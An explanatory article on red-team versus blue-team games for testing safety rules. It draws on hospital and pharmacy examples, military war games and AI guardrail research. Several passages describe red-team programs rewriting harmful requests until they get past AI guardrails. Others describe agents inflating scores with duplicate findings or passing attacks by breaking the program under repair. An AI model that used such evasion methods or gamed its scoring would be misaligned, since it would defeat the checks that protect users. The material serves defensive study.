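# Red-team versus blue-team games for testing safety rules and policies

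## What is a red-team versus blue-team game?

A red-team versus blue-team game is a method for testing a set of safety rules. The red team looks for cases where someone is harmed even though everyone followed the rules, and for cases where the rules fail to stop something they should have stopped. The blue team changes the rules to address each case. The red team then attacks the changed rules, and the two teams keep taking turns until someone ends the game. The method grew out of military war games and computer security. Researchers now apply it to the rules around AI systems, but a hospital could also use it to test its drug procedures, or a parliament to test a bill.

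Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to sign before a patient gets a strong painkiller, and the second nurse may sign by telephone. The red team points out that a tired nurse can misread the label, ring a colleague who signs on trust, and give ten times the right dose with both signatures. This is a *hazard*, a concrete case in which harm occurs even though people followed the rule set, or because the rule set failed to block it. The *rule set* is the current version of the rules, policy or filter under test. The blue team responds with a *patch*, a change to the rule set that now requires the second nurse to read the label in person. A good patch also prevents similar hazards, such as a colleague signing a stack of forms in advance. Hazards that share a cause, and that one good patch would therefore prevent, form a *hazard class*. A *round* consists of an attack, a judgement and a patch.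 In the next round, the red team may notice that the patch causes *over-blocking*, which means that it forbids harmless cases. For example, on a ward with only one nurse at night, a patient in pain must now wait until morning for the painkiller.

A *referee*, who may be a person, a program or an AI model, decides whether the story about the telephone is a real hazard or a far-fetched one, and whether the patch fixes it. In computer security, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the group with this role the *White Team*. It judges the exercise, enforces its rules, scores both sides and normally draws the lessons afterwards. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the red team imitates an adversary to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The two teams compete in the game, but they share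 the aim of improving the defence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "hazard" in its looser everyday sense, for any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The game needs the narrower sense because the red team is looking for faults in the rules. Strong painkillers, for example, are dangerous whatever a hospital's rules are, so merely pointing out the danger would not reveal a fault in those rules.

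A few more terms are common when the rules concern AI. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards forbid, such as instructions for building a weapon. A *guardrail* is a filter outside the model that checks inputs or outputs against rules. A *model specification* is a developer's description of how its models should behave. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains hard rules that users and outside developers cannot override, and a larger set of defaults that they can.

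The guardrail game in *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a small example with all of these parts. The red team is a program that rewrites harmful requests until one gets past the guardrail. The blue team is a second program that analyzes the successful attack and adds rules to the guardrail. A batch of harmless queries then tests whether the guardrail blocks too much, and the next round begins.

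### Why use an opponent?

People who write rules test them on the cases they had in mind while writing. The rules handle those cases best, so the test comes out well and the author learns little. Trying harder helps only up to a point, because an author who overlooked a case when drafting will tend to overlook it again when testing. OpenAI concedes this problem for its own document, which it compares to a written constitution that "cannot anticipate all possible cases". Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that developers typically cannot foresee and test every way someone might use an AI system in open-ended settings.

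A red team reads a rule without knowing what its author intended. The nurse who wrote the two-signature rule knows that the second signer is supposed to check again, but a red team sees only that a second signature is required. The red team also has a reason to keep searching after its first few tries fail, because the organisation pays it to find cases the author missed.

A further reason is that every patch changes which attack works best, so a list of test cases written before the patch may well miss the new weak spot. For example, nobody would have thought to ask about the night ward before the blue team required a second nurse in the room. To find the new weak spot, somebody has to examine the patched version and attack it.

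There is some evidence that this approach works. Besides the guardrail game, Huang and colleagues ran one on a pharmacy management program with ten known flaws, and compared it with a standard arrangement in which AI agents cooperated on repairs. The game's blue team stopped fewer attacks than the cooperating agents at first, but overtook them in the third round, when it stopped 80%, and reached 90% in the fifth. With only ten flaws, the rise from 80% to 90% is probably a single flaw, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The side effects differed much more. Among the cooperating agents, up to 60% of cases ended with an attack that failed only because the repair had broken the program, while none of the game's cases did. The researchers think this is because the blue team learned exactly where the fault was from the red team's reports, so it didn't need to cut code at random. The defence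 did less well in their guardrail game, where it stopped 45% of attacks.

Paying a red team for each flaw it finds also gives it a motive to pile up trivial ones. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object to treating red teaming as a hunt for as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible. They want the red team to help an organisation find out what it did, or neglected to do, that could lead to failure in the real world.

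### Red teaming, benchmarks and audits

Most red teaming is one-sided. A red team attacks a system and writes a report. The NIST (2025) glossary defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities and does not mention repairing them, though people in the field dispute what else the term should cover. The report may well lead to repairs, but nobody in the exercise attacks the repaired version, so a bad patch can be deployed with a reputation for having passed a red team. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track the findings, fix them and verify that the fixes cause no new problems.

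*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which uses the same method as Huang and colleagues, divides the blue team's turn into locating the fault, writing the patch and checking that everything else still works. If the first patch fails, the blue team gets up to three more attempts.

A *benchmark* is a fixed list of test cases that everyone runs in the same way. OpenAI published one alongside its account of the Model Spec, using a small number of representative scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible. Because the cases stay the same, a benchmark is good for comparing models, but it is poor evidence of how a defence will hold up against an *adaptive attacker*, who changes method after seeing how the current defence responds. A blue team could keep patching until every case passed and still not know what a determined attacker would try next.

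Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, argue that researchers tune attackers against a fixed target and score guardrails against a fixed set of attacks, so nobody finds out how a given attacker would do against a given defender. Their platform connects any attacking program and any defending program to one shared AI model, and another model judges each round. This does not always amount to a red-team versus blue-team game. If the operator leaves off an optional feature that passes hints between rounds, and neither program remembers earlier rounds, the contest only measures the same two opponents repeatedly. A game can also use a benchmark. Huang and colleagues took their red team's goals from HarmBench, a published collection of harmful requests, and left the red team to find a way of getting each one through.

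An *audit* against a checklist checks whether people followed the rules, while a red-team versus blue-team game tests the rules themselves. For example, an auditor who found the two required signatures on every form would pass a hospital ward even if a patient there had received ten times the prescribed dose.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists several ways to make an AI system more transparent, including red teaming, audits and documents such as model cards, in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits. But *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations that build generative AI, describes the boundaries between red teaming, auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. NIST also records a second meaning of "blue team", a group that examines a client's network and recommends fixes, often before any red team arrives. The name of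 an exercise is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a red-team versus blue-team game. It is more useful to ask whether anyone changes the rules during the test, and whether anyone then attacks the changed rules.

### Where the method comes from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank that ran simulations for the US government, used blue for the United States and red for the Soviet Union.

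In the 1960s the Pentagon held a series of secret games, named Sigma, about the growing war in Vietnam. RAND designed and umpired Sigma II-64, which took place in September 1964. The blue side included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay. On the red side a Defense Department official, Harry Rowen, played the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh. Blue opened with moves that closely followed contingency plans already on paper, so the game was in effect a test of those plans. Red declined to meet American forces head-on and worked at undermining the South Vietnamese government. The umpires, known as Control, could forbid moves, and on the first day they ruled out Chinese troops for red and nuclear weapons for blue. (The same kind of power caused a public quarrel over a later exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002.)

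The Sigma game suggested that a gradually escalating bombing campaign would stiffen North Vietnamese resistance. The United States began such a campaign in 1965. Red-team versus blue-team games take from Sigma a strong referee and a capable opponent who tries to beat a written plan. Sigma didn't require anyone to change the plan in response to what the players found, and the government went ahead without fixing the problem.

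Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, began sending red teams against classified systems. Its most famous exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, took place in June 1997. According to Martelle's (2018) *Eligible Receiver 97*, which draws on declassified documents, an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet, while a blue team from several agencies recommended responses. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* reports that the attacks on city power grids and emergency telephone lines were a tabletop game, but that the red team actually entered US Pacific Command's computers. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, later said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had played only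 about 30% of what it could have. Since a red team can stop well short of what it could do, the number of hazards it finds is a minimum.

Some of the problems were in the rules rather than the machines, so better software would not fix them. A Marine Corps general who observed the exercise noted that it was hard to tell a crime from a directed attack, and so hard to decide whether the military or the police should respond. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* briefing included red teams and the validation of solutions to the lessons learned among the next steps, which is an early version of attacking the patch.

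The patches came slowly. Months later, intruders broke into real military networks, an incident the Pentagon named Solar Sunrise. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, the incident confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver: the legal issues were still unresolved and there was no effective warning system. In December 1998, the Department of Defense set up its first joint command for defending its networks, and that command eventually became part of US Cyber Command.

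Locked Shields turned the one-off exercise into a regular, scored event. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has held it every year since 2010. In the latest one, more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, in 16 teams, spend two days protecting the infrastructure of a fictitious country against about 8,000 attacks, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The red team attacks, the blue teams defend, and neutral teams handle the rest of the exercise. One neutral team, the green team, has run more than 4,000 virtual machines for the event, according to the U.S. Army's *2d TSB Cybersecurity Division at the forefront*.

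Points in Locked Shields come partly from automatic checks and partly from human judges, and the organisers can rank the many blue teams because they all face the same scenario. The organisers treat the ranking as secondary. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes scoring as a way to measure and motivate, with the aim of improving everyone's defence. Locked Shields offers a model for running a game about rules repeatedly, with neutral staff and a common score. But it mainly trains people, who leave with what they have learned. In a game about rules, the learning has to end up in the rule set, which is why Huang and colleagues could reset both of their programs after every round and still make progress.

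## How is a game played, round by round?

Two games can end with the same *defence success rate* (the share of attacks that fail against the rule set) even though one produces a much stronger rule set than the other. Much of this difference comes from choices the organisers make before the first attack.

### Choices before the first round

Someone has to write the rules before anyone can attack them, so the blue team in effect moves first. The red team then studies a fixed target, which is realistic because a fraudster can also read the rules before choosing a scheme. The last move matters just as much, because a game that ends on a patch leaves a rule set that nobody has attacked. The organisers can avoid this by giving the red team one more turn after the final patch.

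They also have to decide what each side may see. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game played over a guardrail for AI agents, which are models that act for a user through tools such as banking software. The guardrail approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It can give a reason so that the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the job, but an attacker can read the reason too. Before the game began, a guardrail that gave the same fixed refusal every time let through 30.3% of harmful goals, and one that gave reasons let through 39.3%.

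Man and colleagues therefore let the red team read exactly the messages that a real attacker could read. The blue team saw the complete record, including whether the red team had later exploited a message. After the game, the guardrail still gave reasons but let through only 31.1% of attacks. When the researchers repeated the game with the messages hidden from the red team, the guardrail let through 39.5%, no better than before any play. By the same logic, a red team that tests a hospital procedure or a tax law should get the full text, because nurses and tax advisers can read it.

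The number of attempts allowed limits how hard the red team can try. Man and colleagues allowed five attempts at each harmful goal, and the red team could use notes from earlier attempts in later ones. A rule set that survives five attempts may fail on the sixth, so a defence success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts were allowed. Small samples also make the results erratic. Shen and colleagues ran one attacker against one defence three times, for thirty rounds each, and the *attack success rate* (the share of attacks that get past the rule set) was 20%, 0% and 20%.

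Another choice is whether the blue team may delete rules or only add them. In the guardrail game that Huang and colleagues ran, the blue team could only add rules. An added rule is unlikely to reopen an old hole, but a blue team that cannot delete rules is stuck with any that turn out to forbid too much. Man and colleagues let the blue team revise its rules, and required each rule to state when it did not apply so that a rule written in response to one breach would not cause broad refusals. They did not let the blue team change the instructions that define what the guardrail is for. A blue team that could rewrite those instructions could win by redefining harm. *OpenART* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents, similarly keeps the agent's task and the evaluator fixed while the attacker adapts, so if later attacks do better, it is because they improved and not because the test got easier.

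The remaining choice is the referee. Its rulings are easiest to trust when plain facts can settle a case. Man and colleagues used a program that inspects the simulated environment. It counts a harmful payment even if someone later reverses it, and it ignores what the attacker or the agent claims to have done. Shen and colleagues planted made-up account numbers in the system under attack so the referee could tell a real leak from an invented one. Where they needed an AI judge, they used a different model from the ones playing. In the guardrail game by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, so the attacker and the judge may well have shared some blind spots.

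The referee also needs to record what stopped each attack. In one run by Shen and colleagues, a deliberately minimal defence blocked nothing but still had a defence success rate of 100%, because the model behind it refused all thirty attacks on its own.

Some cases are too unclear for any referee to decide. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which trains a guardrail against a growing archive of attack strategies, discards every case that its verifier cannot judge. That is sensible for training data, but a game about written rules should keep such cases, because they often point to vague wording that needs a patch.

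### The loop

With these choices made, every round follows the same steps.

1. The red team attacks the current rule set until it runs out of attempts. It describes each hazard in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
2. The referee judges each claimed hazard. Would harm really occur, and does the rule set really let it happen? Failed attacks are worth a look as well. Shen and colleagues have the model answer even the attacks that the defence blocked, without delivering the answer, so that the judge can tell a dangerous attack from a feeble one.
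3. The blue team diagnoses the cause and works out which other cases would get through for the same reason. In the game by Man and colleagues, the fault could lie in a decision to approve an action or in a message that gave too much away, and the two need different repairs.
4. The blue team writes a patch, aimed at the whole hazard class if possible.
5. The organisers check the patched rule set on harmless cases. Man and colleagues pair each harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting, with the same tools, so the guardrail cannot tell them apart by their surface features. Without harmless cases, they note, rejecting everything would look like the best strategy.
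6. The organisers rerun the old attacks, because a patch can undo an earlier one.
7. The patched rule set becomes the current one, and the red team attacks again.

If a patch blocks harmless cases or lets an old attack succeed again, the blue team returns to its diagnosis before the next round starts.

### A pharmacy assistant in three rounds

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. Its only rule is never to advise taking more than the dose on the label.

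In round 1, the red team plays a customer with flu who has bought two products. The label on the tablets allows eight a day, each with 500 mg of paracetamol, for a total of 4,000 mg. The label on the cold remedy allows four sachets a day, each with 500 mg, which adds 2,000 mg. The assistant confirms both doses, and the customer takes 6,000 mg in a day. The limit for an adult is 4,000 mg, and an overdose can destroy the liver. Real packs warn against combining paracetamol products, but the assistant's rule covers only the dose. The referee adds up the doses and accepts the hazard.

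The blue team bans all questions about combining products, and the attack now fails. The patch also passes the check on harmless cases, but only because those cases, which the blue team wrote with the old rule in mind, all concern single products.

In round 2, the red team asks whether a customer may take paracetamol with a vitamin C tablet. The assistant refuses, which is over-blocking. The red team also finds that the ban has not removed the original hazard. A customer can ask about the tablets in the morning and the sachets in the afternoon, and the assistant will answer both questions because each is about a single product.

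The blue team now deletes the ban and rewrites the original rule. Before advising a dose, the assistant must ask what else the customer has taken that day, add up each active ingredient across all the products, and never advise a total above the daily limit. Customers get an answer about vitamin C again, and splitting the question no longer works. If the game had allowed only additions, the ban would have stayed, and the blue team would have had to write an exception for every harmless combination it could think of.

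In round 3, the old attacks all fail, so the red team describes a traveller with a pack of painkillers from the United States, where paracetamol is called acetaminophen. The traveller has taken 3,000 mg from the American pack and wants to take 3,000 mg from a British one. The assistant treats the two names as different ingredients, finds each dose below its limit and again approves a total of 6,000 mg. The blue team adds a list of alternative names, which the assistant must check before adding up doses.

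The flu patient and the traveller belong to the same hazard class because in both cases the assistant fails to recognize that it is dealing with a single substance. The round 2 rewrite fixed only part of this class, although it looked complete. The round 1 ban was worse, but a blue team scored only on stopping attacks would have had no reason to improve on it.

### A guardrail over four rounds

Huang and colleagues played the loop with AI models in every role. They put the guardrail in front of a model with weak safeguards, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so that any improvement would be easy to see. For each harmful prompt, the red team could refine its strategy over up to three rounds, with up to ten attempts in each. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then looked for what the successful attacks had in common and wrote general rules to add to the guardrail. To test for over-blocking, the researchers generated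 three harmless prompts for every harmful one. They played four rounds of the whole game.

The guardrail stopped none of the attacks at the start and 45% in the last round. The average number of turns the red team needed for a breach rose from 1.50 to 11.09. The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail blocked, stayed low. The researchers put the cost at $1.00 for the first round, $4.31 for the fourth, and about $11 in all.

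The patches made attacking much more laborious, but at the end the red team could still get over half of the harmful prompts past the guardrail within thirty attempts each. The 45% counts every prompt on which the red team gave up after thirty attempts, so a more persistent red team might have lowered it. The average of 11.09 turns leaves those prompts out, so it understates how much harder the red team had to work.

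The game also ended with a patch. Huang and colleagues scored each round's attacks against the guardrail from the previous round, so the 45% is for the guardrail before the final patch. They tested the final version on old attacks and outside test sets, but not on new attacks from the red team.

Later guardrails stopped more of the attacks from every earlier round, which shows that new rules did not undo old ones. This is weaker evidence that the rules work on unfamiliar attacks, because the blue team had based the rules on many of these same attacks.

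The outside test sets were unfamiliar, but at least one was too easy to show much improvement. On JailbreakBench, a published collection of harmful requests, the guardrail stopped 96% before the game and 99% after it. The same unpatched guardrail stopped none of the attacks in the game, so a high benchmark score does not show that a guardrail will stop other attacks.

Man and colleagues report a larger improvement, though the figures from the two games are not comparable. Their finished rules, run on a stronger model than the one used in the game, cut the average attack success rate across three agents from 78.4% to 14.1%, while the agents still completed more than 85% of harmless tasks. The attacking model in this final test had taken no part in the game. It adapted to the guardrail's messages within each attempt, but its five attempts at each goal were independent, so it could not carry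 what it learned from one attempt to the next. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who had prepared against the finished guardrail might find other failures.

### Turning findings into regression tests

A *regression test* is a stored case with a known right outcome, which engineers rerun after every change to catch returning faults. Every hazard that the referee accepts can become one. The flu patient's test would list the two products and their amounts, and require that the assistant never advise a total above 4,000 mg of paracetamol. It should not require particular words, because the assistant can phrase a correct answer in many ways. The vitamin C question should also become a test, one that requires the assistant to answer it. Otherwise the blue team could pass the tests by bringing back the ban.

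Changes other than patches can also bring back an old fault. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) looks at AI assistants inside products such as clinical research platforms. An assistant's behaviour can change when the supplier releases a new version of the model, someone edits the instructions, or the documents it consults change, even if the rest of the product's code stays the same. In the pharmacy, an assistant running on a new model might stop asking customers what else they have taken, even though the rule still requires it. The pharmacy would therefore need to rerun its tests after every update, including updates that seem unrelated to safety.

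Zhou also points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so testers often have to define correct behaviour statistically. A single passing answer to the flu patient's question proves little, so the testers would need to ask it many times, after deciding how many failures they will tolerate.

The same method works for rules that people follow, but more slowly. A hospital can record each hazard as a short account of what went wrong. Whenever it amends the procedure, someone rereads the accounts and checks whether the same things could still go wrong under the new text.

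A blue team can pass such tests by learning the stored cases one by one. To prevent this, the organisers can withhold some cases from the blue team and test its patches on these *held-out attacks*. If they had held back the case of the traveller's American painkillers, they would have seen in round 2 that the rewrite was incomplete.

Researchers can also store the attackers themselves, which can look for new ways around a patch instead of just repeating old attacks. Man and colleagues kept every earlier version of the red team and chose opponents for each round from the whole collection, favouring those that exposed current weaknesses. When they used only the latest version as an opponent, the finished guardrail let through 36.2% of harmful goals instead of 31.1%. They trained each guardrail only once, so the five-point gap could be partly luck.

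### When the referee changes the terms

In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military war game that cost $250 million, the referee changed the terms after the red team had won. US Joint Forces Command ran the game that summer to test new ideas about fast warfare with superior information, so they were in effect the rule set. A blue team of 350 people played the American forces of 2007. A red team of 90, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile power in the Persian Gulf. The referee, a group called the white cell, ran the simulation and had the authority to intervene.

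Slate distinguishes scripted war games, in which both sides have to make certain moves, from the rarer "free play" games. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised free play and announced that the red team "has the ability to win here".

The red team won almost at once. The blue team issued an ultimatum demanding surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. Missiles and speedboats loaded with explosives sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes. Kernan told the white cell to refloat them.

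Van Riper described what followed in a secret report, the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The white cell ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, the white cell had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships that the blue team needed to continue. The rules for fighting at night changed three times in three days, and under one version only the blue team could start combat. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Zenko writes that the white cell made the red team put its air defences in the open and forbade it to shoot at transport planes. Van Riper gave up command after six days. A week later, when the blue team could not gather enough force to capture four islands, the white cell told the red team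 to script a surrender on two of them.

*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a press briefing, gives the organisers' side. Kernan said Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. Thousands of real troops were taking part alongside the simulation, and their transport planes were available for only 36 hours, so they could not wait for imaginary chemical weapons to disperse. Kernan also blamed the simulation for some of the losses. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. This put the simulated fleet within sight of the enemy shore, when it would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at commercial traffic.

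These are good reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have sunk so quickly, and to refloat the ships. Stopping after ten minutes would also have wasted most of the game, and the blue team used what it had learned to fend off later attacks. The scripting is much harder to defend, because once the referee was choosing the red team's moves, a blue victory was no longer evidence for the ideas under test. The command admitted in its final report that it had constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted". According to Zenko, officials still told the press that the game had validated all 11 major concepts. But Kernan said at the briefing that only two of the four primary ones were ready to go forward.

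*Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) calls the game "a poster child for how not to design or run a wargame", though Anderson had been on the red team and was hardly neutral. Zenko thinks the game was useful because it exposed the weakness of the ideas. The blue commander, B. B. Bell, came to a similar view and went on to set up at least 20 red teams. But the command that wanted to validate the ideas was also giving orders to the referee, which is a bad arrangement even when everyone is honest.

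Practical limits need not ruin a game if the organisers announce them before the first round. If Van Riper had known about the 36 hours, the red team could have planned around them. Shen and colleagues use software that defines a successful attack before a contest begins, and they keep that definition throughout. If the terms must change during a game, the organisers can record the result under the old terms and start a new count.

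They also have to pass the findings on to people who can act on them. Zenko writes that Van Riper gave six copies of the report to senior leaders at the command and never received any feedback. A National Security Archive researcher asked for its release in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to declassify part of it (National Security Archive, 2024).

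## How are hazards and patches scored?

The organisers also have to decide how many points each hazard and patch is worth. This matters most when the players are AI models that learn from their scores, because training pushes them towards whatever earns points most easily, even if it doesn't improve safety.

### Points for the red team

The simplest rule gives one point per hazard. Suppose a swimming pool's rules require a lifeguard on duty during opening hours and tell staff to mop the poolside every hour. One red team notices that the rules don't stop the lifeguard from selling tickets while on duty, so a swimmer could drown unseen. Another notices that nobody has to mop the corridor, where a visitor could slip and bruise a knee. The second team then reports the same problem in the showers, the changing rooms, the café and six other places. All ten reports belong to one hazard class, because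 a rule to mop every wet floor would fix them all.

The table compares the two teams under five scoring rules. A bruise has a severity of 1 and a death has a severity of 10,000. The assumed accident rates are five slips a year in each place and one drowning every fifty years.

| Scoring rule | Ten wet floors | One distracted lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One point per hazard | 10 | 1 |
| One point per hazard class | 1 | 1 |
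| Severity, added up over hazards | 10 | 10,000 |
| Severity times yearly likelihood, added up over hazards | 50 | 200 |
| Severity, counted once per hazard class | 1 | 10,000 |

A plain count gives ten times as many points to the wet floors as to the lifeguard hazard, and an eleventh wet floor takes a minute to find. Counting classes of hazard removes the reward for variants but scores a bruise the same as a death. Adding up severities ranks the lifeguard hazard above the wet floors here, but a program that produced 10,000 variants of the wet floor would match its score. Counting severity once per class prevents that too, but still gives full points to far-fetched disasters, such as an aeroplane crashing into the pool, which is why likelihood is added to the scoring.

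Programs do produce variants in such numbers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 in which programs found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final, in which seven programs looked for 63 known flaws. After a memory failure, one of them, Lacrosse, produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 in all. If every proof had counted equally, it would have beaten a program that proved all 63 flaws once each. Instead, it earned 1.5 points for its proofs and came last.

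According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning program, the contest rewarded unique flaws and penalised teams for sending several patches for one root cause. Four of the seven programs therefore worked out the smallest set of patches that would stop every attack they knew of. Applying a patch and seeing which hazards it stops is a practical way to identify hazard classes, but the patch has to leave everything else working. Closing the pool would prevent both the slips and the drowning without showing that they share a cause.

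A red team rewarded for each hazard also has a reason to submit doubtful claims in case some are accepted. DARPA's contest reduced a team's points on each challenge according to the share of its submissions that were correct. A team lost almost nothing if 90% were correct, 6% of its points if half were, and 13% if 40% were. (These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴, where *a* is the share correct.) The penalty was mild enough to let teams experiment, but without it the team Theori would have scored 16.3 points more and finished second.

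Organisers can also reward novelty, so that the red team does not keep repeating one successful trick. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a group of attackers to hide security flaws in changes to real programs, and a group of defenders to spot them. Every fifty rounds they replaced the weakest player in each group. They ranked players by how often they won and by how much they differed from the most similar player in their group, judged by six features of an attack. When the researchers dropped both the replacement and the diversity bonus, the attacks covered 3.2 of the six features instead of 5.4, and the defenders' accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. Novelty makes a poor score by itself, because a hazard can be new but trivial. Pahwa and colleagues used it only to decide which players to keep, and rewarded the attackers for attacks that worked.

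### Severity times likelihood

Few organisations can estimate how often a hazard will occur, such as one drowning every fifty years, so many use a *risk matrix* instead. This is a grid with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The standard criticism comes from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Two users may also give the same hazard opposite ratings. Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the severe hazards are the rare ones.

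For example, suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 is high on one scale and low on the other, so the grid rates it medium. Its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, so the grid rates it low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as much. Every medium hazard in this example has a lower risk than every low one, because two numbers with a fixed sum have a larger product when they are closer together. Patching the medium hazards first would therefore leave the greater risks until later.

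Severe hazards are usually rare, because organisations work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the objection on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but every infection that the grid rated medium carried more risk than any it rated low. They produced the error Cox described only by adding invented infections that followed the trend in the data. They conclude that such grids should inform decisions but not drive them.

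This is a fairly weak defence of the grid, since none of the twelve infections reached the top two ratings, where a mistake would do the most harm. The low rating also covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends scales on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one before, because they better separate very large risks from very small ones. Vatanpour and colleagues already used such scales, so adopting them does not remove the problem. In a game, a grid is good enough for deciding which hazards to discuss first, but it is a bad basis for points because a red team can gain a lot by arguing a borderline hazard into a higher band.

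Likelihood is even harder to estimate when someone causes the harm on purpose, because an attack that nobody had thought of may happen daily once somebody publishes it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It replaces likelihood with scores for how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Two more scores measure the damage, based on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools and how many different tasks it works on. The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities.

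A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get level 0. A hazard's score can therefore go out of date even if the rule set stays the same.

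### Points for the blue team

The usual measure of a defence is the defence success rate. A swimming pool that never opens would score 100% on it, so the organisers also have to charge a patch for over-blocking, which the false positive rate measures. One way to combine the two is

score = defence success rate − λ × false positive rate,

where λ is the price of over-blocking. Suppose one filter stops 90% of attacks and blocks 2% of harmless requests, while another stops 97% and blocks 30%. With λ = 1, the first wins by 88 points to 67. With λ = 0.2, the second wins by 91 to 89.6. The organisers should settle the price before the first round, since it can decide which patch is better.

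How heavily to penalize false positives depends on what is at stake. Out of caution, Anthropic set the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many harmless requests about computer security, and gave them a wider safety margin than on earlier models. Pahwa and colleagues instead set a 10% limit on the false positive rate and raised the penalty during training whenever the rate went above it.

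In AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, each team attacks the others' filters and defends its own. The blue team runs a moderation service that must block or allow each message to a chatbot. The organisers mix the rival teams' attacks into a much larger stream of 5,000 harmless conversations, which contain about 60,000 messages over two hours, and penalise the blue team for blocking harmless messages. A filter that wrongly blocked just 1% of them would raise 600 false alarms. The red team must make the chatbot break the rules and also get past the moderation service.

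The large share of harmless traffic makes the test realistic and much harder than one with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. The defender trained by Pahwa and colleagues caught 84% of dangerous code changes and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. If 10 changes in 1,000 are dangerous, it will catch about 8 and raise 99 false alarms, so about 92% of its alerts will be wrong. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may well stop reading the alerts.

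AI Village also recommends measuring how long attackers take to find a reliable way past a defence, and how long the blue team takes to respond. Two blue teams with the same defence success rate can differ greatly on both measures.

A patch can also break the thing it protects. In the code-repair game that Huang and colleagues ran, a defence counted as a success only if the attack failed and the program still worked. After each patch, the blue team restarted the program and checked that its pages still responded. The researchers also recorded the ordinary defence success rate, which is the share of attacks that failed for any reason. The difference between the two rates is the share of flaws that the blue team "fixed" by breaking the program. If nine of ten attacks failed, but six of them only because the program had stopped working, the ordinary rate would be 90% and the true rate 30%.

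This correction did not change the score of the game's blue team, but it lowered the cooperating agents' score by up to 60 percentage points, because so many of their repairs had broken the program. The game also needed 18% less text processing than the cooperating agents, which the researchers attribute to the red team's precise reports. Their test of whether the program worked only looked for error messages and missing pages, so it might miss a patch that made the pharmacy program record the wrong stock without showing an error.

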